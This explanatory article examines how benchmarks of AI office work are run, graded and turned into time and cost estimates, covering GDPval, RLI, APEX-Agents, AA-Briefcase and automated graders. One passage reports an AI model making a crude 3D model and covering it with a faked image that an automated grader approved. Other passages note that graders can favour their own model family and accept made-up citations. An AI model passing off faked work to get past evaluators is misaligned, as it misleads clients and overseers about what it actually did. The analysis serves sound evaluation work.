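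The harness also included a critic, a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would. It opened the files, took screenshots and compared them with the brief, then sent the work back for changes until it approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. It reports that the critic improved results but doesn't say by how much. Fable 5's 15.8% is therefore a score for a model with a reviewer and many chances to revise. This is a reasonable way to measure what AI can do, since a customer could use the same setup, but someone who types in a request and accepts the first result should expect worse results.

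The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token, the small chunk of text in which AI companies measure usage. The Center for AI Safety chose these limits so that most projects would finish before reaching them. The limits are fair for comparing ability but not value for money, since Fable 5 had three times the budget of Opus 4.8 and roughly twice the automation rate. Both limits are below the $200 that clients paid for the median RLI project.

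The setup may still hold models back on some projects. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents have to use less capable alternatives.

### Training for the test

Anyone has been able to download the 220 tasks in GDPval's gold subset since September 2025. Developers could train a model on those tasks or on thousands of similar ones. There is plenty of evidence that researchers train on similar tasks.

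In *WorkGenesis*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 20,000 practice tasks for 65 O\*NET occupations. Their software searches the web for real documents from an occupation, then has an AI model write a request, extra files and a rubric (a list of grading criteria) based on them. A strong model completes the tasks, and a smaller one learns to imitate it. The smaller model's rating on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval rose from 1053 to 1352. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 112,686 tasks in a similar way and raised a model's rating from 879 to 1565.

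The two teams used different versions of the test, so the ratings of 1352 and 1565 are not on the same scale. Both teams started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but its rating before training was 1053 in one paper and 879 in the other.

In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call GDPval their "in-domain" benchmark, meaning that it tests the kind of work they trained their model to do. Training on 4,000 practice tasks raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) from 32.4% to 51.0%, as graded by an AI judge using GDPval's rubrics. A model from the same family with 235 billion parameters scored 48.0%.

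This kind of training is legitimate, and at least some of the improvement carries over to other tests. Zhu and colleagues' model improved from 13.4% to 25.2% on APEX-Agents, and Pan and colleagues' improved from 2.2% to 14.8% on OfficeQA, which asks questions about office documents. But Zhu and colleagues collected their training examples in Stirrup, the harness they also used for the tests, so their model had also been trained to use the tools. After this kind of training, a GDPval score is still good evidence that a model can do GDPval-like tasks, but weaker evidence that it can do a job with different files, tools and expectations.

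Evidence of training on the gold subset itself is much thinner. Mercor has extended GDPval with new tasks and compares five models' scores on the original and extended versions:

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's extended version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
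| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The models could have dropped this much because they had seen the public tasks, or because Mercor's new tasks are harder. The drops were also uneven, with Fable 5 going from last place to first. That is stronger evidence that some models had seen the tasks, but harder tasks could also change the order. One way to find out would be to test a model released before September 2025, since it can't have trained on the published subset. All five of these models came out later. If an older model also fell by 20 points, that would mean the new tasks are harder.

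Benchmark builders can keep their tasks private to prevent models from being trained directly on them, as Artificial Analysis does with all 91 AA-Briefcase tasks. It publishes a separate example project that doesn't count towards the score. RLI's builders have released only 10 of their 240 projects. It is less clear whether APEX-Agents is private. Mercor says in *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* that the full set stays private so that nobody can train models on it. But Brand and Burnham listed all 480 original tasks as public in February, and Artificial Analysis marks the version it runs as not private.

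When a benchmark's tasks are private, outsiders can't check them for faults. Brand and Burnham checked GDPval's public tasks and found two that relied on web pages that no longer worked. About 5% asked for work set at a time that has since passed, such as an outlook for the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can now look up what happened. A dozen or so flawed tasks out of 220 hardly affect a comparison between models that score 40% and 70%, but they could decide the order of two models that are a couple of points apart.

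### Companies that sell both tests and training data

Mercor and Surge AI publish benchmarks and also sell the training data and services that AI companies need to do well on them. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* advertises more than 50,000 tasks that developers can license for training, including 2,620 under the name APEX Agents and a dataset called GDPVal. Mercor promotes its catalogue as the same data that the top AI labs use. Surge AI offers ready-made data and training services on the website where it publishes its benchmarks, and has promoted its work improving an Nvidia model. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) ranked leading models on 150 workplace tasks in one of Surge AI's reinforcement learning environments, a type of simulated workplace that developers also use for training.

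A low score can help these companies sell data. If the best model passes only 10.8% of tax assignments, its developer has a reason to buy more tax data, so the seller has an incentive to choose difficult tasks and a strict pass mark. A sale could also distort the ranking if one developer had trained its model on thousands of tasks by the same experts in the same format. Mercor keeps its test tasks private, which would prevent a model from memorising the answers but wouldn't remove this advantage. Readers would need to know which developers bought which data to judge how much it matters.

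These interests are a reason to want independent results, but they don't justify dismissing the tests. The companies sell data, which is also how they came to know so many tax lawyers and bankers who can write realistic tasks. And anyone can check the rule that Anna's adviser should have mentioned.

### What to ask about a reported score

Two scores with the same benchmark's name on them may come from quite different tests. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that the company leaves out seven GDPval tasks that involve judging video or archive files. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) leaves out 19 and uses the remaining 201. The main versions of GDPval also differ in other ways:

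| Who ran it | Tasks | Harness | Attempts per task | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 220 | Varied by model | 3 | How often experts preferred the AI's work to a professional's, or called it a tie |
| Artificial Analysis | 220 | Stirrup | 1 | Rating against other AI models |
| Mercor | 213 | Stirrup | 4 | Average score from an AI judge |

Grok 4.6's 86.0% from Mercor therefore doesn't mean that it beats GPT-5.2 Pro, which won or tied 74% of its comparisons with professionals. Before comparing two scores, a reader should ask:

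- Which harness did each model use? If they differ, part of the gap may come from the tools, the instructions or a critic like RLI's.
- How much effort was the model set to use? On AA-Briefcase, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1796 at its maximum setting, 1758 one step down and 1681 at "high". That is the difference between second and tenth place.
- What was the budget? When AA-Briefcase came out, Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 4 cents. The open model GLM-5.2 was only about 90 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 for less than a quarter of the cost.
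- How many attempts did the model get, and which ones counted? A model with an independent 70% chance of passing each attempt would succeed at least once in four tries 99% of the time (1 − 0.3⁴), but all four times only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Real models are less random than this. Bennett and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 56.3% of APEX-Agents tasks, the most of any model, although Claude Fable 5.1 did better on single attempts. Someone who can't check every result may prefer Astra's consistency.
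- Who ran the test, and what do they sell? Zeng and colleagues describe the 1612 rating of WorkPilot-27B, another model they trained, as "locally estimated", meaning that they calculated it themselves. AI companies also run many of the tests that they report when they release a model, and they can choose a harness that suits it. An outside tester usually has no model to promote, but it may have training data to sell.

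## Grading the work

Benchmark builders can score a model's work, such as a spreadsheet or legal memo, in several ways. They can ask experts which of two deliverables is better, check the work against a list of criteria, inspect a database after the model has finished, or have other AI models choose between competing versions. These methods measure different things and are prone to different errors, so a score of 60% can mean something quite different depending on the method.

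### Blind comparison by experts

GDPval's expert graders read the request and the reference files, compared the unlabeled deliverables, and explained their choices in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Scoring one model on the 220 tasks therefore took 1,980 comparisons, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

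The experts often disagreed. To measure how much, the researchers gave each verdict a value H, which was 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between expert graders averaged 70.8%, on a scale where a pair scores 100% for picking the same winner, 0% for picking opposite winners, and 50% if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Two people flipping coins would average 50%, so the experts were a little less than halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. In OpenAI's second review of GPT-5 work that had lost, about 23% of the ratings favoured the model's version.

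Some graders are too generous to the model and others are too harsh, but these errors mostly cancel out over 1,980 comparisons. They cancel out less within a single occupation, which has only five tasks.

The graders may have been able to tell which deliverables came from AI. The researchers removed model names from the file names but didn't edit the contents. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. These clues could have influenced the grades given by an expert who disliked AI writing or had a favourite chatbot. Nobody knows how much this affected the results, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that many graders share.

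A single verdict also combines qualities that a customer might want to judge separately. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first overall and did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on following instructions and calculating correctly. A finance department that reformats everything it receives might still have been better off with GPT-5.

### Checking the work against a rubric

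With a rubric, much of the expert judgment happens before any model attempts the task, when an expert writes the criteria. The grader then only has to decide whether the work meets each one.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of grading by rubric. In one task, the agent has to find a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the company's annual accounts. Rubrics in the original benchmark had between one and ten criteria, averaging about four, and an agent had to meet all of them to pass the task. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the work one criterion at a time, using the request, the agent's answer and a log of the files the agent had changed.

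Giving credit for partial work can greatly change the score. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score on the benchmark, passing 24.0% of tasks, but it met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task.

To test the grader, experts labelled 747 criterion results without seeing its verdicts. The grader disagreed with them on only 11, passing seven they had failed and failing four they had passed. It also made no errors when grading the experts' own model answers to all 480 tasks.

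These results are impressive, but this grading is much easier than deciding which of two reports is better. A ratio is either right or wrong, and 422 of the 480 tasks asked for a short message instead of a file. The bigger risk is a flaw in the rubric. The expert who writes it might overlook an acceptable answer or forget to require something any client would expect. Other experts attempted 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks from scratch and found minor problems with the prompt, rubric or accompanying information in 10% of them. Mercor then fixed these problems.

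Rubrics for longer documents are much more detailed. The legal AI company Harvey built a benchmark called LAB, and LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one of the benchmark's tasks. The agent must review the documents for a fictional $458 million acquisition, find the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents, and the memo passes only if it meets all 57.

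With a rubric that long, even a very accurate grader can fail a flawless answer. In the APEX-Agents test, the grader wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that the work had met. If a grader made such errors at random, a flawless answer would pass a rubric with four criteria about 93% of the time (0.981⁴), but one with 57 criteria only about a third of the time (0.981⁵⁷). The real problem is probably smaller, since the APEX-Agents grader made no mistakes on the experts' own answers, but it is still a good reason to use more than one grader on a long rubric.

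Artificial Analysis uses three models to grade Harvey LAB-AA, its own version of Harvey LAB. The benchmark has 120 private tasks with 44 to 90 criteria each, and GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 each check every criterion. A task earns a third of a point for each grader that passes it on every criterion.

A deliverable can still lose all of that credit if it contains a material hallucination, a significant false statement about the case. One AI model lists suspicious statements with quotes from the deliverable and the source documents. A second model rechecks each statement and can dismiss it or change its severity. A memo that attributes a termination clause to a contract without one could score zero even if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis added this rule after studies by Harvey in which hallucinations were a main reason experts preferred one thorough response over another.

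The hallucination check covers only the documents in the case. It ignores citations to statutes and court decisions, so a made-up precedent could go unpenalized unless one of the criteria catches it. The rule now rarely affects the best models' scores. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra with 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so the rule can cancel its credit on at most about 3% of the tasks checked. The all-or-nothing rubric denies credit more often. Before the hallucination rule existed, Artificial Analysis reported that the leader, Claude Fable 5, passed every criterion on 14.2% of tasks.

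Other benchmarks give partial credit. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model and the pitch deck to go with it. Its rubrics average 150 criteria per task, each weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10 by importance. The score is the weight of the criteria the work met, divided by the total weight.

Lau and colleagues warn that deliverables scoring above 95 can still be unfit for clients. Suppose the criteria for a pitch deck have a total weight of 600, and the deck misses only a critical one, with a weight of 10, about the company's valuation. It scores 98%, but no bank would send it to a client. When bankers rated how close each deliverable was to something they would send to their boss, they judged none "sendable as-is", although the best model, GPT-5.4, had met just over half of the weighted criteria.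 The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better, but a high rubric score still wouldn't mean that the work was ready to send.

### Checking the final state of a database

Some office work consists of changing records instead of writing documents, so code can grade the result. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow, agents use simulated business systems such as customer service, human resources and email. Each run starts with a fresh copy of a database of made-up records. After the agent finishes, a program queries the database to check what has changed.

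For example, if the task were to move an employee to another department, one query might check that the employee's record shows the new department, and another might check that nobody else's record has changed. The agent can use any method to reach that result. Artificial Analysis runs 1,117 of these tasks three times each and counts an attempt as a success only if it passes every check.

Checking a database with a program is the closest that grading office work comes to testing code. The program gives the same work the same grade every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is unaffected by slide layout. Its main weakness is that it can check only what the database records.

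*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) criticises EnterpriseOps-Gym for grading agents on the final state of the database, which may not show whether they followed procedure. For example, a company may require staff to validate a transfer before carrying it out. If an agent skips that step and the transfer happens to be valid, the final records may look the same as if it had complied. Artificial Analysis says some EnterpriseOps-Gym checks cover compliance with procedures, but these checks can detect compliance only where it leaves a record in the database. CRM-Agent-Bench therefore also checks which tools the agent used and what it told a simulated customer.

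*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business tasks that compares the final database with the correct one. For 30 of the tasks, the builders added a written criterion for the agent's reply, because an agent could update every record correctly and still, for example, reveal a hotel's confidential classification. The small number suggests that database checks are enough for many administrative tasks, at least in a benchmark designed around them. They would not work for the touring band's stage plot, because there is no correct database entry to compare it with.

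### Elo ratings from automated graders

Paying experts for a year's worth of work is impractical when a tester wants to add every new model within days of its release. Artificial Analysis instead uses automated graders, which are AI models that judge the deliverables.

In GDPval-AA, its version of GDPval, the firm randomly labels two models' submissions for the same task A and B and gives them to one of three graders: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. The grader receives the request, the reference files and both submissions, with documents converted to text and images, and decides which submission is better. Gemini 3.8 Flash handles every task that involves audio or video. The first version used a single grader, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*.

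The earliest matches pair each new model with a wide range of opponents. Later matches mostly pair models with similar ratings, because a match between equals is more informative than one with an obvious favourite. The firm then calculates the ratings that best fit all the results, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

An Elo rating is a way of expressing these strengths that originated in chess. On the conventional scale, the chance that a model beats an opponent is

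P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the model's rating minus the opponent's. Only the gap matters, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. To fix the numbers in place, Artificial Analysis sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at exactly 1600.

On 26 November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, 266 more than DeepSeek. Assuming the conventional 400-point scale, its expected share of wins against DeepSeek is 1/(1 + 10^(−266/400)), or about 82%. The table applies the same formula to other opponents, with every model at its maximum effort setting.

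| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Expected wins for Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1600 | 266 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1730 | 136 | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | 36 | 55% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | 9 | 51% |

First place therefore means very little here. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, their margins of about 26 points combine into a margin of about 36 points for the gap, so Opus 5.5 could plausibly win anywhere from 46% to 56% of matches between the two. The lead over Claude Opus 5 is much too large for rating error to explain.

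The current version of the method, v2.1, also allows for unreliable graders. The usual calculation assumes that each grader has some chance of reversing the verdict that the models' strengths would produce. If that chance is 10%, a model with an 82% chance of winning would win about 76% of its matches (0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 18%). The percentages in the table are therefore estimates of the results with perfectly reliable graders, and the real matches are probably closer.

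This correction handles random errors but not a preference that all three graders share. If they all liked longer reports, the models that write longer reports would rise in the ranking, and the margins of error would not reflect this bias.

### Why a high rating doesn't mean usable work

If 20 models prepare the same tax return and all get the amount owed wrong, graders can still decide which return is the least bad, and the model that makes the least bad returns will get the highest rating. A model rated 1866 could therefore produce work that is nearly all excellent or nearly all unusable. Readers who know that Opus 5.5 would beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 82% of the time can't tell how good Opus's work is unless they also know how good DeepSeek's is.

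The ratings would mean more if the comparisons included human work. Artificial Analysis did something like this in June 2026, when it set human performance on GDPval-AA at 1000. A model rated 1200 would then be expected to win 76% of comparisons with a professional, which an employer can understand. But in September, Artificial Analysis changed the anchor to make the ratings more stable as it added new models, and v2.1 uses DeepSeek instead.

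A model in the middle of the field makes a steadier anchor for the scale than an entrant that loses nearly every match. A model that wins 95% of its comparisons with professionals would be about 510 points above them, and one that wins 99% would be about 800 points above, so a few verdicts out of every hundred could move a rating by nearly 300 points. The firm could keep DeepSeek at 1600 and still enter the professionals' deliverables as another competitor, to show readers where human work falls on the scale.

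Changing the anchor also makes old ratings useless for measuring progress. GPT-5.2 led the first version of GDPval-AA with 1428, which can't be compared with 1866 because the graders, the harness and the scale have all changed since.

Even with a human anchor, a comparison would not fully show whether the work is usable. A model might win because of an attractive layout despite making an error that would get a consultant fired. RLI's evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work, which tests usability more directly but still depends on their idea of a reasonable client.

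### Combining a rubric with comparisons

AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of messy office projects, uses both a rubric and comparisons. Automated graders first check each submission against pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether it reached the right conclusion from the right evidence. Graders then compare pairs of submissions twice, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. The firm converts the rubric results into artificial matches between models so that they can be put on the same scale as the comparisons, then combines the ratings for the rubric, analysis and presentation.

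Readers can learn more from the component scores than from the total. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led on the rubric and on analysis, while Claude Opus 4.8 was tied for first on presentation. Artificial Analysis also found that no model met more than half of the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks. Comparing two models on one of those tasks would still have produced a winner, and readers would need the rubric scores to see that the winner's work was poor.

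The combined rating lets strength in one part make up for weakness in another, so a model can partly offset wrong figures with attractive slides. In Harvey LAB-AA, by contrast, one material hallucination cancels everything else. The stricter rule suits work that goes straight to a client or a court. The combined rating is probably a better guide for drafts that a colleague will check and correct, although the rubric score alone is more useful to a reader who cares mostly about accuracy.

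AA-Briefcase's rubric graders also can't check citations against their sources. They receive the submission but not the source files it cites, and their instructions are to accept a citation if it is specific and well formed. A model could therefore cite an email that doesn't exist and still pass a criterion that requires a citation, though a false claim based on that email might fail a different criterion.

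### Whether automated graders can replace experts

Several teams have compared automated graders with human experts, with very different results:

| Benchmark | What the graders decided | Automated grader and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which deliverable is better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| BankerToolBench | Whether the work meets one criterion | 88.2% | 84.6% |
| APEX-Agents | Whether the work meets one criterion | 98.5% | – |

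The percentages come from different kinds of tests, so small differences between the rows mean little. Overall, though, automated graders do well when an expert has already broken the job down into specific questions, and much worse when they have to judge a whole deliverable.

The BankerToolBench result is the most encouraging, because bankers' files are far more complicated than the short messages in APEX-Agents. Lau and colleagues built a grading agent that can open spreadsheets, run calculations and look up company filings, and they gave it a guide to investment banking conventions. It agreed with bankers about as often as bankers agreed with one another, and its scores barely changed when the researchers ran it again. Bankers still had to write 150 good criteria for each task, so the agent replaced them only in applying the criteria.

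GDPval's automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, had no such list and had to choose between two deliverables as an expert would. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Coin flipping would score about 50%, so the grader's agreement above chance was only about three quarters of the experts'. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably. For example, it had no internet access and had trouble with sounds other than speech.

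The average also hides lower agreement about strong models, which are the ones people most want to compare. Both the grader and the experts agreed more often about weak models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's and was seldom better.

#### Favouring their own style

The GDPval grader, which was also made by OpenAI, agreed with experts less often on OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier research that found language models tend to favour their own answers. Some of the drop was to be expected, since people also disagree with each other more about strong models. But the grader came closer to the rate at which people agree with each other when it judged other companies' models, which suggests some favouritism.

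Evidence from rubrics is more reassuring, though limited. When Gemini 3 Flash graded its own work on APEX-Agents, it wrongly gave itself credit for one of 84 criteria, an error rate similar to that for other models. With so few criteria, the true rate could easily be several times higher. Artificial Analysis checked the three graders in Harvey LAB-AA for bias towards their own model families and found very little. Vidgen and colleagues suggest that well-defined criteria leave less room for favouritism, which fits all three results.

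The risk that a grader will favor its own company's models is greatest in open-ended comparisons, which GDPval-AA uses. Having three graders from different companies reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. If Claude Opus 5 gave Claude models 10 percentage points more wins than they deserved, their overall share of wins would rise by about 3 percentage points, because Opus 5 grades about a third of the matches. Their ratings would rise by roughly 23 points, more than twice the gap between first and second place.

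The ranking suggests that favouritism doesn't dominate the results. In late November, Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second and third, although neither company had a model among the graders. OpenAI did have one, yet none of its models made the top 15. The AI graders could still all favour a style that human clients don't like, and the ranking wouldn't reveal this because every competitor in GDPval-AA is an AI model. Testing for that would require experts to regrade a sample of the matches.

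#### The RLI experiment

The clearest warning comes from the Center for AI Safety, which tried to automate the grading of RLI. Its grader was an agent that opened the AI's work and the freelancer's in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the agent's acceptance threshold until it accepted about 3% of the projects by four older models, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators accepted. They then used the grader on two newer models.

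| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Across the 240 projects, human evaluators accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while the automated grader accepted about 43. Someone relying on the grader would have thought AI could do nearly three times as much of this work as it really could.

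The grader was much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, and it correctly placed both new models well above the older ones. The Center for AI Safety concludes that an automated grader is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people in measuring what AI can do.

Its explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. In one project, the client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A person who opened the 3D file would notice the bad model at once. But AI agents are still weak at using 3D software, and an automated grader with the same weakness is likely to look at the picture and approve it.

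This probably also explains why the adjustment made on older models failed on newer ones. A threshold can produce the right number of acceptances even when individual verdicts are wrong. It worked for models whose failures were obvious, such as missing files or broken images. Newer models' work looks better on the surface, so the grader misses a larger share of their failures. If this explanation is right, the error will tend to grow as models improve, until graders learn to use the software too. Even the rankings could be wrong if one model's bad work looks much better than another's.

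A tester can reduce this risk by having experts grade a sample of work from each new generation of models, and by readjusting the automated grader whenever its grades differ from theirs. Checking that a new grader agrees with the old one is a weaker safeguard. When Artificial Analysis upgraded the graders for several of its benchmarks in August 2026, the rankings stayed largely the same and scores rose slightly, but two AI graders can agree because they make the same mistakes. People at Scale AI still evaluate RLI projects by hand.

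## Turning a score into time and money

An employer can't work out from a win rate how much time or money a model would save. When GDPval came out in September 2025, OpenAI estimated that leading models could complete its tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios pointed out in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that this estimate covers only the model's running time and fees, not the human work around it. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated that a professional who checks GPT-5's work and redoes the failures would be only 1.12 times as fast as one working without it.

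### GDPval's formula

The calculation uses four averages from the gold subset:

- H is the time a professional needs to do the task alone, 404 minutes.
- R is the time a professional needs to review the model's work, 109 minutes.
- M is the time the model takes, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.
- w is the model's win rate, 39% for GPT-5, which stands in for the share of its work that a professional would accept.

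Suppose a worker gives the model one try. Waiting for the deliverable and reviewing it takes M + R minutes, whatever the result. If the work is good enough, the worker is done. If not, which happens with probability 1 − w, the worker does the whole task by hand, which takes another H minutes. The expected time is therefore

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives the speedup of 1.12. The worker saves about 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. Without review and rework, the speedup would be 404/4.5, or about 90.

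The model saves time only if T is less than H, so w must be greater than (M + R)/H. With GPT-5's numbers, that threshold is 113.5/404, or about 28%. The table shows the effect of other win rates when M, R and H stay the same.

| Win rate | Expected time | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 404 minutes | 1.0 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 60% | 275 minutes | 1.5 times |
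| 80% | 194 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

Even a model that never failed would make the worker only 3.6 times as fast, because the worker would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, that limit would have risen only to 3.7. The older GPT-4o won just 12.5% of its comparisons, well below the break-even rate, so using it would have slowed the worker to 0.87 times normal speed.

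The worker could also keep trying until the model succeeds. If each try has the same independent chance of success, this takes 1/w tries on average, for a total time of (M + R)/w. By this estimate, GPT-5 makes the work 1.39 times faster. But a model that fails a task once may fail it every time, in which case each retry wastes another 114 minutes. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a worker can improve the prompt after a failure and gets quicker at reviewing with practice.

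The cost formula is the same with dollars in place of minutes. An unaided professional costs $361 per task, a review costs $86, and GPT-5 costs about 76 cents. The expected cost with GPT-5 is 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307, which is 1.18 times cheaper than the unaided professional. Without review and rework, it would be 474 times cheaper.

These models are long out of date, and their numbers only illustrate the method. The same formula gives a somewhat better result for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that the model won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons and worked more than 11 times as fast as experts, at less than 1% of the cost. If H and R stayed the same, the model took at most 37 minutes per task, and a worker using it would be at least 1.5 times as fast as one working without it. The worker could do something else during those 37 minutes,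 and counting only the worker's own time raises the figure to about 1.8.

### How much the assumptions matter

Most of the inputs are uncertain, and some of the assumptions clearly favour one side. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for GPT-5.

| Assumption | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| As in the GDPval paper | 1.12 times |
| Only clear wins are good enough | 1.08 times |
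| The average task takes 569 minutes | 1.24 times |
| Review takes half as long | 1.32 times |
| Somebody also reviews the professional's own work | 1.20 times |
| The worker redoes only bad or catastrophic work | 2.2 times |

The paper defines w as how often graders preferred the model's work, but the 39% seems to include ties, since OpenAI later listed GPT-5 with 35.5% clear wins and 38.8% wins or ties. Counting ties is reasonable because a deliverable as good as the professional's doesn't need redoing.

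The experts who wrote the tasks estimated how long each one takes. Other professionals in the same occupation checked the estimates, but nobody timed the work. For the same 220 tasks, the paper gives an average of 404 minutes in its savings calculation but 9.49 hours (569 minutes) in its summary of the tasks. Using the longer average lowers the break-even win rate from 28% to 20%.

Using averages also hides the effect of task length. GPT-5's failures waste more time if they fall mostly on long tasks, and win rates on GDPval did drop with task length. Suppose half of the tasks take 100 minutes and the model wins 45% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins 33%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the worker is now only 1.07 times as fast. This example is invented, but any drop in the win rate on longer tasks makes the speedup smaller than the one calculated from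 averages.

The review time, R, is the average time experts took to grade a task the first time they saw it. They had to compare deliverables and explain their choice, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have to do. But a reviewer about to sign a tax return may check it more carefully than a grader who only has to pick the better one. R could therefore be too high or too low, and this matters more as models improve because R sets the upper limit on the savings.

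Using median wages matters little if the same person does the work and the review. GDPval's experienced professionals probably earned more than the median, but doubling their pay would leave the cost ratio at 1.18 because both tasks would cost twice as much. The ratio does change if a junior employee does the work and the reviewer earns twice the assumed wage. The expected cost then rises to about $393, and using GPT-5 loses money.

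Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing reviewed AI work with unreviewed human work is unfair to the model. In many offices, a manager would check the professional's work too. They also don't account for cases where the professional's deliverable is unusable.

The most important assumption is that the worker throws away every deliverable that loses. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, replaces this assumption with a range. GPT-5 makes the worker 3.56 times as fast if failed drafts take no time to fix, and 1.12 times as fast if every failed draft needs a complete redo.

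OpenAI's second review of GPT-5's losing work helps to narrow that range. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ratings, about 3% of the total, were for harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Most of the other ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and the rest favoured the model. A worker who redid only the bad and catastrophic work would therefore redo about 18% of all deliverables (0.29 × 0.61) and be about 2.2 times as fast. Some of the accepted work would be worse than a professional's, which may be fine for an internal memo but not for a client. So the 1.12 figure is probably too low for most offices, but a sevenfold or tenfold gain would require much less review.

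### Errors that the reviewer misses

Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the reviewer catches every failure, and they acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. A simple extension adds the expected loss from errors that get through:

C = M + R + (1 − w)H + eL

Here M, R and H are costs in dollars. L is the loss when a serious error reaches a client, and e is how much more often this happens with AI than when professionals work alone.

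About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were catastrophic, which is 1.8% of all its deliverables. If reviewers miss one in ten catastrophic deliverables and professionals never produce any, e is about 0.18%. Both assumptions and all the losses in the table are invented.

| Invented loss per missed error | Expected loss per task | Net saving per task |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2 | $52 |
| $10,000 | $18 | $36 |
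| $30,000 | $55 | −$1 |
| $100,000 | $183 | −$129 |

GPT-5 saved about $54 per task, so a missed error that costs about $30,000 cancels the saving if it occurs once in 550 deliverables. Insulting a customer will usually cost an online shop far less than that, but acting on a wrong diagnosis could cost a hospital far more. If professionals also make catastrophic errors, e is smaller, and it is negative if they make more of them than the model does.

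Lijo suggests leaving L open and calculating the loss per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile, which is the saving per task divided by the increase in errors per task. He applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made an average of 0.245 more errors, so GPT-4 was worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer later took less than 47 minutes. It would probably take longer if a client had already acted on the advice.

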